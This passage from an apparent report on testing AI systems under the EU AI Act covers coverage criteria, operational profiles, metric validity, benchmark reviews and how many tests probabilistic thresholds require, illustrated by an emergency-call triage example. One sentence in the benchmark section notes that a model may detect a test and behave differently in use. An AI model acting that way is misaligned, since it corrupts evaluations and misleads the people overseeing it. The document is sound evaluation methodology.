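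The results from Harel-Canada and colleagues are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about neuron coverage in general, because the only errors they counted were successful adversarial attacks. Results might differ on a test set of unaltered photographs.

Researchers have since proposed many other criteria based on a network's internal activity. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, measures how much the test inputs differ from the training data. NLC, published in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

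Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC lacks the monotonicity that Weyuker asked for, because adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

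No single criterion has replaced neuron coverage, and Kim and colleagues point out that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing the candidates. They recommend using artificial faults in the meantime. A tester damages copies of the network, for example by training them with bad settings, and counts how many of these copies the tests distinguish from the original.

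Other researchers measure coverage of the inputs instead of the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that testing gives more assurance when it combines both kinds of measure, and that measures tied to the network's structure are burdensome when developers retrain it often. A provider choosing risk controls has another reason to prefer input coverage, because the share of caller groups or noise levels that the test cases include is the same for every option. If one option is to retrain the network, the same test cases will activate different neurons in the old and new versions, so the provider can't compare the two figures for network coverage.

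### The ISO/IEC specification on testing AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, 2025) adapts a series of international software testing standards to AI. It keeps code coverage but gives it a smaller role. Structure-based techniques apply in unit testing, where testers check the pieces of ordinary code below the level of the AI model. In the emergency-call system, these would include the code that cuts a recording into segments and the code that compares a score with the threshold.

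The specification adds two levels of testing for AI. In data quality testing, testers examine the model's data, including whether it is representative. In model testing, they check whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context of use. Both usually come after unit testing and before testers combine the components. If a system contains several models, testers do this for each one.

The provider chooses tests by listing what could go wrong, ranking the risks by likelihood and consequence, and picking a kind of test for each. For example, if the data may be biased, the provider tests how representative it is. The specification also has sections on common and AI-specific coverage measures.

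TS 42119-2 gives a provider a sensible way to connect tests with risks, but it doesn't fully serve the first aim of Article 9(6), because a provider could follow it, assign a test to every listed risk and never compare two controls. It also isn't a European harmonised standard.

### The operating domain and the operational profile

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system should work. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in real use. For the emergency-call system, the operating domain includes callers who whisper, and the profile might show that they make one call in several thousand.

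Weyuker thought that test adequacy should not depend on a program's expected usage profile. She imagined a text-formatting program whose testers check some features only lightly because they know that secretaries will use it for letters. A manager then gives the "adequately tested" program to programmers. Features that nobody was going to use, she wrote, "have a way of becoming used". If testers have covered only certain environments, she suggested stating this restriction in the program's specification and warning users about the untested environments.

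Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose can serve as the restriction she had in mind. But the provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't ignore the manager who gives the program to the wrong people.

Providers sometimes restrict a system's intended purpose because their tests cover too little. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five practitioners, three of them from a medical device maker. That firm's research director described a small company that wanted to sell image-analysis software for use with any camera. The US regulator asked what the company had tested it on and approved it only for the one camera model used in the tests. Restricting the operating domain is itself a risk control and is often quicker than collecting more test data, but it protects people only if deployers respect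 the restriction.

### Deriving test cases from hazards and misuse

A provider can start by listing the conditions that could cause each hazard. In the emergency-call system, the main hazard is a low urgency score for an urgent call. That might happen when a caller whispers because there is a burglar in the house, when a child calls, when the line drops words, or when the caller is unusually calm. Each of these conditions needs test cases, even if it is rare.

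People who know the setting will think of conditions that developers miss. The device maker's chief data scientist told Crabtree and colleagues about dust on images, patients who couldn't hold still and body parts that got in the way, none of which had appeared in the training data. The way people organise their work also affects results. Rates of missed disease and false alarms differed when health services in England put the firm's software at two different points in their screening process. Five interviews can't show how common such problems are, but a provider can easily ask its own deployers the same questions.

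Testers also have to imagine how people might misuse the system. A security expert in the same study said that someone could trigger a car's emergency braking by flashing headlights at its sensors. Drivers often flash their headlights without meaning harm, so a provider could reasonably foresee this. In the emergency-call example, dispatchers might stop listening carefully to calls that the system hasn't flagged. A test that uses only recordings would not include that behaviour.

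### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a sensor may work as designed and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

Developers can test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They have to search for the ones they don't know about, for instance with long test drives, randomly varied simulations and reports from vehicles already in use. They aim to make both groups of scenarios small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

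Nobody can calculate what share of the unknown scenarios the tests cover, because nobody has a list of those scenarios. But test results can be used to estimate indirectly how likely a new kind of problem is to appear. Suppose a provider samples 10,000 calls at random from real use and finds 20 kinds of problem that each occur exactly once. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next call contains a kind of problem not yet seen is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If this figure falls with further testing, the search is making progress. The estimate holds only for calls like those in the sample, and it does not measure how severe the unseen problems are.

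### Combinations of conditions and user groups

A system may handle each condition well and still fail when two occur together. Suppose the provider distinguishes six languages, four levels of background noise, three types of phone connection, four age groups and three types of emergency. That makes 864 combinations, and many will be too rare for the provider to find recordings.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. A common version requires every pair of values, such as "Polish" and "loud background", to appear together in at least one test, which a few dozen well-chosen calls can achieve. The method is good for finding failures that depend on two conditions, but one or two calls per pair can't show how often such a failure happens.

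A provider should combine user groups with each other and with conditions of use. In the tests of the British police database, the gap between Black women and Black men appeared only when the laboratory combined ethnicity with sex. If every recording of second-language callers comes from a quiet room, the test includes the group but not the street noise that may make these callers much harder to understand.

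### A probabilistic model of the operating domain

Covering every condition is not enough to calculate an error rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains why, using the example of a program that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. Two testers each use 1,000 photographs.

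| | Dogs | Cats | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German ratio of dogs to cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The program passes with the first tester and fails with the second, although both included dogs and cats and measured correctly. They could have agreed by weighting their results by the real proportions of three dogs to four cats, which gives 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

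For a railway, the proportions are much harder to obtain. Wiesbrock's method starts with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur in the operating domain and its possible properties. For a system that detects obstacles in front of a train, the list includes types of track, curves, signals, road crossings and weather. The modeller divides each property into classes, such as light wind and strong wind, and enters how often each class occurs by itself. Some of these figures come from weather services or railway institutes.

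The modeller then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as the rule that it doesn't snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as high-speed lines having gentler curves, and the modeller can set how loosely they hold. An algorithm uses these dependencies to calculate probabilities for the combinations, so the modeller doesn't have to fill in a large table by hand. Testers draw random cases from these probabilities, turn each one into a concrete scene ("fast" might become 87 km/h) and run it in a simulator.

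The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that modellers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. The method also includes a stopping rule. Once the provider sets the required accuracy and confidence level, standard statistics give the number of random cases to run.

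An average error rate can still hide unequal treatment. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes drawing a separate sample for each group and applying the limit to each.

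The proportion of test calls that come from each group of callers can also determine which control a provider chooses. In the emergency-call test, second-language callers made 100 of the 500 urgent calls, and the system missed 26 of those and 14 of the other 400. Suppose retraining would halve the misses among second-language callers, while a noise filter would cut the misses among everyone else from 14 to 6. Retraining would then prevent 13 misses in the test and the filter would prevent 8, so the provider would choose retraining. But if second-language callers make only 5% of urgent calls in real use, and the miss rates within each group stay the same, the filter would prevent 19 misses per 1,000 urgent calls and retraining would prevent about 6.5.

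| Share of second-language callers | Missed with retraining | Missed with noise filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 5%, as in real use | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Retraining does better in the test, but the filter would result in fewer missed calls in real use. The filter would still leave second-language callers with a miss rate of 26%. A provider that corrects the proportions but sets no limit for each group would therefore choose the filter, which does not help second-language callers, the group the system serves worst.

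Wiesbrock's model contains only what the modeller thought of, so it can't produce the unknown scenarios described in ISO 21448. The railway example also leaves out the dependencies between trains and cars, such as drivers slowing down before a crossing. The model is largely untried. A research project used a rudimentary version to produce test scenes for a railway system, but Wiesbrock describes a thorough trial on a specific AI system as the next step.

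Random sampling according to the profile is also inefficient for rare dangers. If one call in 100,000 comes from someone hiding from a burglar, a random sample of 10,000 calls will probably contain none. The provider should include several hundred such calls, check their results separately, and weight them by their true frequency when it calculates the overall rate. Wiesbrock's method of reweighting old test results makes this possible, as long as every condition has some test cases. The overall rate is less certain than it would be with a random sample of the same size, because a few groups of cases get most of the weight.

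This also largely settles the disagreement with Weyuker, because the provider can choose test cases according to hazard, including rare conditions, and use the profile only to weight the results.

### A good safety record and a closed road

A system can perform very well on average even if its tests missed some conditions of use. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have covered 200 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. Then several of the cars drive into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, and the company pauses its freeway rides.

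The 200 million miles are very good evidence about the average. The cars met rain, cyclists and roadworks as often as these occur where the company operates, so nobody had to model the operational profile. But the total doesn't show how many of the miles were on freeways or near a closure. If closures were rare enough, a car could handle every one badly and the average would barely change. The injury figures also leave out incidents in which a car enters a closure and hurts nobody.

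The closure is poor evidence about the cars' average performance, because a handful of cars in the wrong place can't outweigh 200 million miles. But it does show that the cars could fail in a condition that any driver will eventually meet. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a shared weakness in the software rather than bad luck.

Roadworks are a known scenario, but the combination of a freeway, a closure and patrol cars blocking the lanes may have been unknown. The incident alone doesn't show whether the company had failed to test this combination or had tested it and judged its own cars good enough. The company would need more test cases if it hadn't tested the combination, and a better control or a stricter criterion if it had. The freeway pause works in either case because it removes the condition from the operating domain until the company knows more.

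A provider preparing a first release under Article 9 has no such record. It must choose its tests based on hazards, foreseeable misuse and an estimated profile, and it will have far fewer test cases than the taxi company has miles. A small random sample is even less likely to contain closures, whispering callers and other rare conditions, so it is even more important to include them deliberately.

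## Whether the metrics measure the harm

A provider that has collected recordings of whispering callers, second-language callers and callers in moving cars still has to decide what to measure. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the easiest figure to compute, but it can rise while a system becomes more dangerous.

### Accuracy, hazardous failures and harm

Suppose the provider of the emergency-call system retrains it and runs both versions on the same 10,000 recordings.

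| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls flagged | 460 | 420 |
| Urgent calls missed | 40 | 80 |
| Non-urgent calls wrongly flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Non-urgent calls correctly left alone | 8,900 | 9,300 |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share of urgent calls missed | 8% | 16% |

The retrained version is more accurate but misses twice as many urgent calls. Non-urgent calls make up 95% of the test, so a modest improvement on them outweighs a serious decline on urgent calls. A program that never flagged a call as urgent would be 95% accurate, which is better than the original.

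The share of urgent calls missed is a rate of hazardous failure, because it counts events that can lead to harm. Harm occurs when someone's condition worsens because a dispatcher answered late. The miss rate can rise while the rate of harm falls. The retrained version raises 400 fewer false alarms, so dispatchers may reach the unflagged calls sooner. If one missed caller in 10 came to harm with the original and one in 25 with the retrained version, the original would harm four people and the retrained version about three. The provider can't get those fractions from recordings and has to estimate them from dispatch records or a trial in a control room. Until it has done so, the miss rate is the safer guide.

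The European Commission has warned against relying on accuracy in the narrow sense. Its request for standards, quoted in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026), defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It treats "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, as only one of several possible metrics. Providers have no European standard on which metrics to use instead. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on the part about accuracy.

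Published safety tests rarely measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In 166 of them, the main or only result was a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they graded severity.

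Yu and colleagues also show how to convert a failure rate into an expected cost. In one benchmark, the language model GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of prompts designed to extract copyrighted material. They multiply this rate by the share of such prompts in real use (about 1%), the chance that a failure leads to a legal claim (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and typical damages of about $32,000. The expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year.

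Several of these factors are rough guesses, and the result measures cost to the company, while the AI Act concerns harm to people. A provider would have to replace the legal factors with the chance that a failure hurts someone and how badly. Writing out the chain still helps in choosing controls, because each control acts on a particular factor. A filter lowers the failure rate, and restricting who may use the system lowers the share of dangerous queries.

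### Validity and repeatability

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply ideas from the social sciences to this problem. People can't observe a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care directly, so they infer it from what they can record. A metric's validity is how well it measures what it is taken to measure. Its repeatability, which Jacobs and Wallach call test–retest reliability, is how closely repeated measurements agree when what they measure hasn't changed.

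Repeating a test reduces the effect of random variation but does not improve its validity. For example, ruler readings of a person's height vary a little, but their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging thousands of these reports gives a very stable figure that is too high, especially for men.

Health care in the United States has a more serious example of a stable metric that measures the wrong thing. Some programs give extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, and the software that selects these patients uses the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Costs are easy to record, and adding them up again gives the same total. But a patient with poor access to care costs less than an equally sick patient with good access. Jacobs and Wallach describe one such model in which only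 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and White patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

A relevant metric can also be too unstable to use. The share of urgent calls missed is clearly relevant to the emergency-call system, but if the system contains a language model whose answers vary, it might miss 3.6% on one run and 4.4% on the next. With a limit of 4%, the provider wouldn't know whether the system had passed. In one real case, a model based on pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

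### Eight configurations of one model

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives the most detailed recent example of how much a good accuracy figure can conceal. Yorke used eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions that members of the UK parliament had asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Accuracy meant agreement with labels that human coders had already assigned. The configurations differed in choices that any public body might reasonably make either way, such as whether the prompt included examples, mentioned the historical period or asked for reasoning before the answer.

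Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But for 24.3% of the questions, the label depended on the configuration. Two configurations that are each wrong on 30% of questions can disagree on up to 60% of them if they make their mistakes on different questions. In a screening program, two equally accurate versions would then turn away different people.

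Yorke also ran the default configuration five times without changing anything. On average, two runs differed on 2.78% of labels, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. A provider comparing risk controls needs this baseline, because if 3% of a system's answers change after a control is added, the control may have had no effect.

All eight configurations gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one, so agreement between configurations did not guarantee correctness. When Yorke dropped every question on which the configurations disagreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. This also removed half of the questions on public lands. A provider could raise measured accuracy in the same way, without intending to mislead, by discarding "ambiguous" cases before a test, and those may be the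 cases in which people most need protection.

Her result on human review matters most for the choice of controls. She tested a rule that a person would check any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. In the default configuration it flagged 36.0%, and the remaining answers were 83.6% accurate. With step-by-step reasoning it flagged only 0.9%, and the remaining answers were 68.7% accurate, almost the same as for all answers. Option B in the emergency-call example, sending uncertain calls to a dispatcher, relies on a similar rule. If a later change to the prompt pushes nearly every score above the limit, that control will stop working even though the rule is still in place.

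The overall ranking of the topics parliament discussed was more stable. The same five topics ranked highest in every configuration, although the two largest swapped places in three of them. Whether the errors matter therefore depends on how the results are used. Someone who wants to know roughly what parliament discussed could accept them, but a job applicant could not accept similar errors.

Yorke then examined 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they require checks of this kind. Both sets call for testing and human oversight but let the organisations concerned choose most metrics and thresholds. The UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while the EU documents assign more of the testing to providers. A guide by several national audit offices, including the UK's, recommends running the same prompt several times. The AI Act requires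 consistent performance but names no statistic for agreement between runs. None of the passages she cites addresses the effect of dropping disputed cases.

The experiment has considerable limits. It covers one task, which isn't itself high-risk, and one 2024 model that is several generations old. A better model would make fewer errors, leaving less room for disagreement. The human labels can be wrong, and some questions fit two topics. For example, the coders classified a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis as law and crime, while three configurations classified it as social welfare. Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model may explain part of the difference between configurations. In the configurations with reasoning, the software may have read the confidence score before the model reached its answer. No reviewers took part,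 so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have caught. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for other systems, but a provider can repeat the checks on its own system with few resources.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a way to find the individuals whose result depends on which model a provider picks. The provider trains many models of similar accuracy and counts how many accept or reject each person. If 110 of 200 models reject an applicant and 90 accept her, her conflict ratio is 90/200, or 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. On artificial data, the ratios estimated from 200 models trained on resampled data were close to the true ones. Training that many models is practical for a small screening model but hardly for a large language model.

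Their method has two weaknesses. They counted a model as similar if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, a generous threshold that probably inflates the conflict. And a low ratio shows only that the models agree, and the models also agreed on Yorke's 191 questions.

### Proxy labels and uncertain reference answers

All these figures depend on the reference answers. Often the true answer isn't on record, so the provider substitutes something that is, called a proxy label. In COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other tools wouldn't reveal the problem if those tools also rely on arrests.

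A proxy label can make a provider choose the wrong control. Suppose the provider of a screening program tests it on 1,000 old applications and treats the recruiters' past decisions as correct. The recruiters had turned away 30 qualified people because of gaps in their employment history, and the program has learned to do the same. The provider retrains the program, which now accepts all 30 and otherwise decides as before. Measured against the old decisions, accuracy falls by three percentage points, so a provider relying on that figure would reject a control that works. To avoid this, the provider could ask people who don't know the original decisions to judge the applications against the requirements of the job.

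Expert judgments contain errors too. Suppose the emergency-call system wrongly classifies 4% of calls and the experts who labelled them were wrong about 5%. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, the system and the labels will disagree on 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 8.6% of calls, so the system will look more than twice as bad as it is. If the system and the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the system will look better than it is. Many testers recheck only the calls on which the system and the labels disagree. This corrects the first distortion but misses the mistakes that the system and the experts share, so the provider should also recheck a random sample of the calls on which they agree.

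Language models are increasingly used to grade the responses of the models being tested. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's concepts to these automated judges, whose grades need the same checks as any other measurement. Yu and colleagues used one in a benchmark of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. On a sample of 30 items, its grades exactly matched an expert's 77% of the time. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, the chatbots' rates of inadequate responses ranged from 9.7% to 12.5%. Given the grader's limited agreement with the expert, a gap of 2.8 percentage points is weak evidence that one chatbot is safer than another.

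### Metrics for groups

An average that is valid for a whole population can be misleading for part of it, as with the overall false match rate in the British police database. Annex IV of the AI Act requires technical documentation to cover accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used, and Article 13 requires providers to give deployers similar information "when appropriate".

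Frohnapfel and colleagues read "specific persons" to mean that providers must also assess performance for individuals. That reading is possible, but they acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the individuals. The duty to report on groups is much clearer.

Group metrics help only if the people who could act on them see them. Police chiefs knew about the bias in the police database for more than a year before the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, did. The ICO learned of it only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

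The provider must also decide which difference between groups counts as unfair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A program that invites 90% of the qualified applicants and nobody else will invite 45 people from the first group and 27 from the second. Qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, but the first group gets more invitations. To invite equal numbers from both groups, the program would have to turn away more qualified people from the first group or invite unqualified people from the second.

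Jacobs and Wallach argue that better measurement can't settle such disputes because they are about what fairness means. They want people to argue openly about values rather than hide the disagreement in the choice of a formula. A provider should therefore state which idea of fairness its metric expresses and why that idea suits the system's intended purpose. It should also check how it decided who was qualified. If biased recruiters assigned that label, equal rates for "qualified" applicants are weak evidence of fairness.

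### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Providers often take their metrics from published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of whether these measure what their names suggest. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% included evidence of their validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

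The counts are approximate, because a second reviewer who coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, a provider can't assume that someone has validated a benchmark just because it appeared at a major conference.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were usable. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for bias often ranked them differently from one another, as did those for refusing harmful requests and those for detecting unsafe content. The scoring method also mattered, because benchmarks on which a language model graded free-text answers tended to produce similar rankings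 even when they were supposed to measure different things.

A low accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, though the difference in correlation was moderate (0.15). Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias. A provider using it to choose between two bias controls might therefore pick one that only improves the model's reading comprehension.

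Two good benchmarks may agree only weakly, because "bias" covers many things and each may measure a different part of it. Desai and colleagues also compared different models, whereas a provider wants to know whether a score changes when it adds a control to one system. To check the metric, the provider of the screening program could train a copy to penalise employment gaps and see whether the score gets worse. If it doesn't, the metric won't help in choosing a control against that hazard. Even a metric that passes this check can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently in use.

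### Harms to fundamental rights

Some lawyers would object that metrics can't capture the most important harms under the AI Act. A standard sorts systems into compliant and non-compliant, as Frohnapfel and colleagues note, while judging an interference with a fundamental right usually requires assessing whether it is proportionate in the particular context. Someone who stays away from a demonstration because police cameras will scan the crowd has arguably lost some freedom of assembly, but a false match rate doesn't include that loss.

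The objection is a good reason not to treat an error rate as a measure of the whole harm, but a weaker reason to leave such harms out of testing, because a provider can also set criteria for qualitative findings before the test. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228 allows for this in a note to its definition of performance, which states that performance can relate to "quantitative or qualitative findings".

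For the screening program, the provider could appoint three reviewers, including an employment lawyer and someone who advises parents returning to work. They would read 60 rejected applications and the program's reasons for rejecting them. The provider would decide beforehand that the program fails if at least two reviewers agree that even one rejection was based on family circumstances. It could repeat the review on the retrained version and use the results to choose between the two. For the police cameras, the provider could ask people who live near a trial site whether they had changed their plans.

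Such a review would probably have to supplement numerical metrics, because Article 9(8) also requires probabilistic thresholds. The reviewers also cannot decide in general whether an interference is proportionate. They may find that cameras keep people away from demonstrations, but whether a police force can justify this depends on what it is looking for and what alternatives it has. Annex C of the draft standard covers acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so providers need not follow it.

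## Probabilistic thresholds and the number of tests needed

In the emergency-call example, sending uncertain calls to a dispatcher (option B) passed with 20 misses in 500 urgent calls, exactly the 4% limit. But another sample of the same size might have produced 14 misses or 27, and a 4% limit doesn't show how many people the system may fail in a year. To make a threshold usable, the provider has to define the event it counts and run enough tests to tell a system that meets the limit from one that doesn't.

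### What the probability refers to

Article 9(8) requires "probabilistic thresholds" but doesn't specify the event whose probability the provider must limit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate the problem with a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. On the second reading, the chance of some rain is close to 100%. Similarly, a single interaction with an AI system will rarely cause harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year can be high, because the risk accumulates across people and over time.

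Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects one in 1,000 applications from qualified people.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The program wrongly rejects a given qualified application | 0.1% |
| It wrongly rejects at least one of a qualified person's 50 applications | 4.9% |
| It wrongly rejects at least one of 200,000 qualified applications in a year | Practically 100% (about 200 expected) |

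The figure of 4.9% is 1 − 0.999^50, which assumes that the errors are independent. If the program reacts to a fixed feature of a person's CV, it may reject one qualified person in 1,000 all 50 times and never reject the others. The rate per application is still 0.1%, but a few people bear all the harm. Both cases would meet the same limit per application, so a provider whose system judges the same people repeatedly should also set a limit per person.

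In a system that runs continuously, a small failure probability per input can become a large one over time. If a component in an infusion pump checks the flow once a second and is wrong once in a million checks, it has about an 8% chance of making an error on any given day. Butler and Finelli give the general formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the failure probability per input is p and the system receives K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). An aircraft computer that handles ten inputs a second, and is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, must therefore have a failure probability of no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

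Gasiola and her colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of probability gives the most convenient result. For example, a provider that equates the probability of a harm with the share of tests in which it occurred has a reason to test very little, because a harm that never occurs in the tests gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and her colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Using a confidence bound also removes the incentive to test little. The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. After ten tests without a failure, the observed rate is zero, but the 95% bound is 26%.

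### The number of tests without a failure

The formula for the number of tests follows from the chance that a bad system gets lucky. A system that fails with probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with confidence C, the provider needs enough tests to push this chance down to 1 − C or less:

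(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If no test fails, the number of tests needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a threshold is about three divided by that threshold. A threshold ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

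Confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was thought to meet the limit before the test.

### Allowing failures, and rejecting a good system

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it often rejects good systems. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The formula limits only the consumer's risk. If the threshold is one failure in 1,000 and the system's true rate is one in 2,000, the system still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests and being rejected.

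The provider can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and running more tests. If it allows k failures, it needs the smallest n for which a system at the threshold would produce k or fewer failures with a probability of at most 5%. For a threshold of one in 1,000, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 1 in 2,000 times | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 1 in 10,000 times |
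|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 69% | 8% |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 54% | 1% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 23% | Under 0.1% |

The producer's risk also affects users. A provider that rejects a retrained version because of one unlucky failure may settle for a warning in the manual, which protects users less.

A provider must also fix the number of allowed failures in advance. If it draws a new sample and retests after each failed test, a system exactly at the threshold, which should pass only 5% of the time, has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

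### What 500 emergency calls can show

For 20 misses in 500 calls, the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate is just under 6%. The tests do not establish, at that level of confidence, that any of the three options has a miss rate below 4%.

| Option | Urgent calls missed | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower the alarm threshold | 15 of 500 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| B: send uncertain calls to a dispatcher | 20 of 500 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
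| C: withdraw the system from one caller group | 14 of 400 | 3.5% | 5.4% |

With 500 calls, the bound falls below 4% only if the system misses 12 or fewer. The provider's original criterion, an observed rate of at most 4%, is much more lenient. A system that really misses 5% of urgent calls would meet it 18% of the time. Article 9(8) doesn't specify whether the observed rate or the bound must meet the threshold, so the provider should specify which when it sets the threshold.

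The sample that would settle the matter depends on how far the true rate lies below the limit. To have about an 80% chance of showing a rate below 4% with 95% confidence, the provider would need roughly these numbers of urgent calls:

| True miss rate | Urgent calls needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 500 |
| 3% | 2,200 |
| 3.5% | 9,100 |
| 4% | No number is enough |

If the provider believes that option B's true miss rate is about 3% of urgent calls, it should collect about 2,200 such calls and accept the option if the option misses no more than 72. If the true rate is 4%, more testing won't help, and the provider needs a better control.

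Limits for separate groups are harder to demonstrate. The test includes 100 urgent calls from second-language callers, which is too few for the provider to show a miss rate below 4% for this group unless the system misses none of them.

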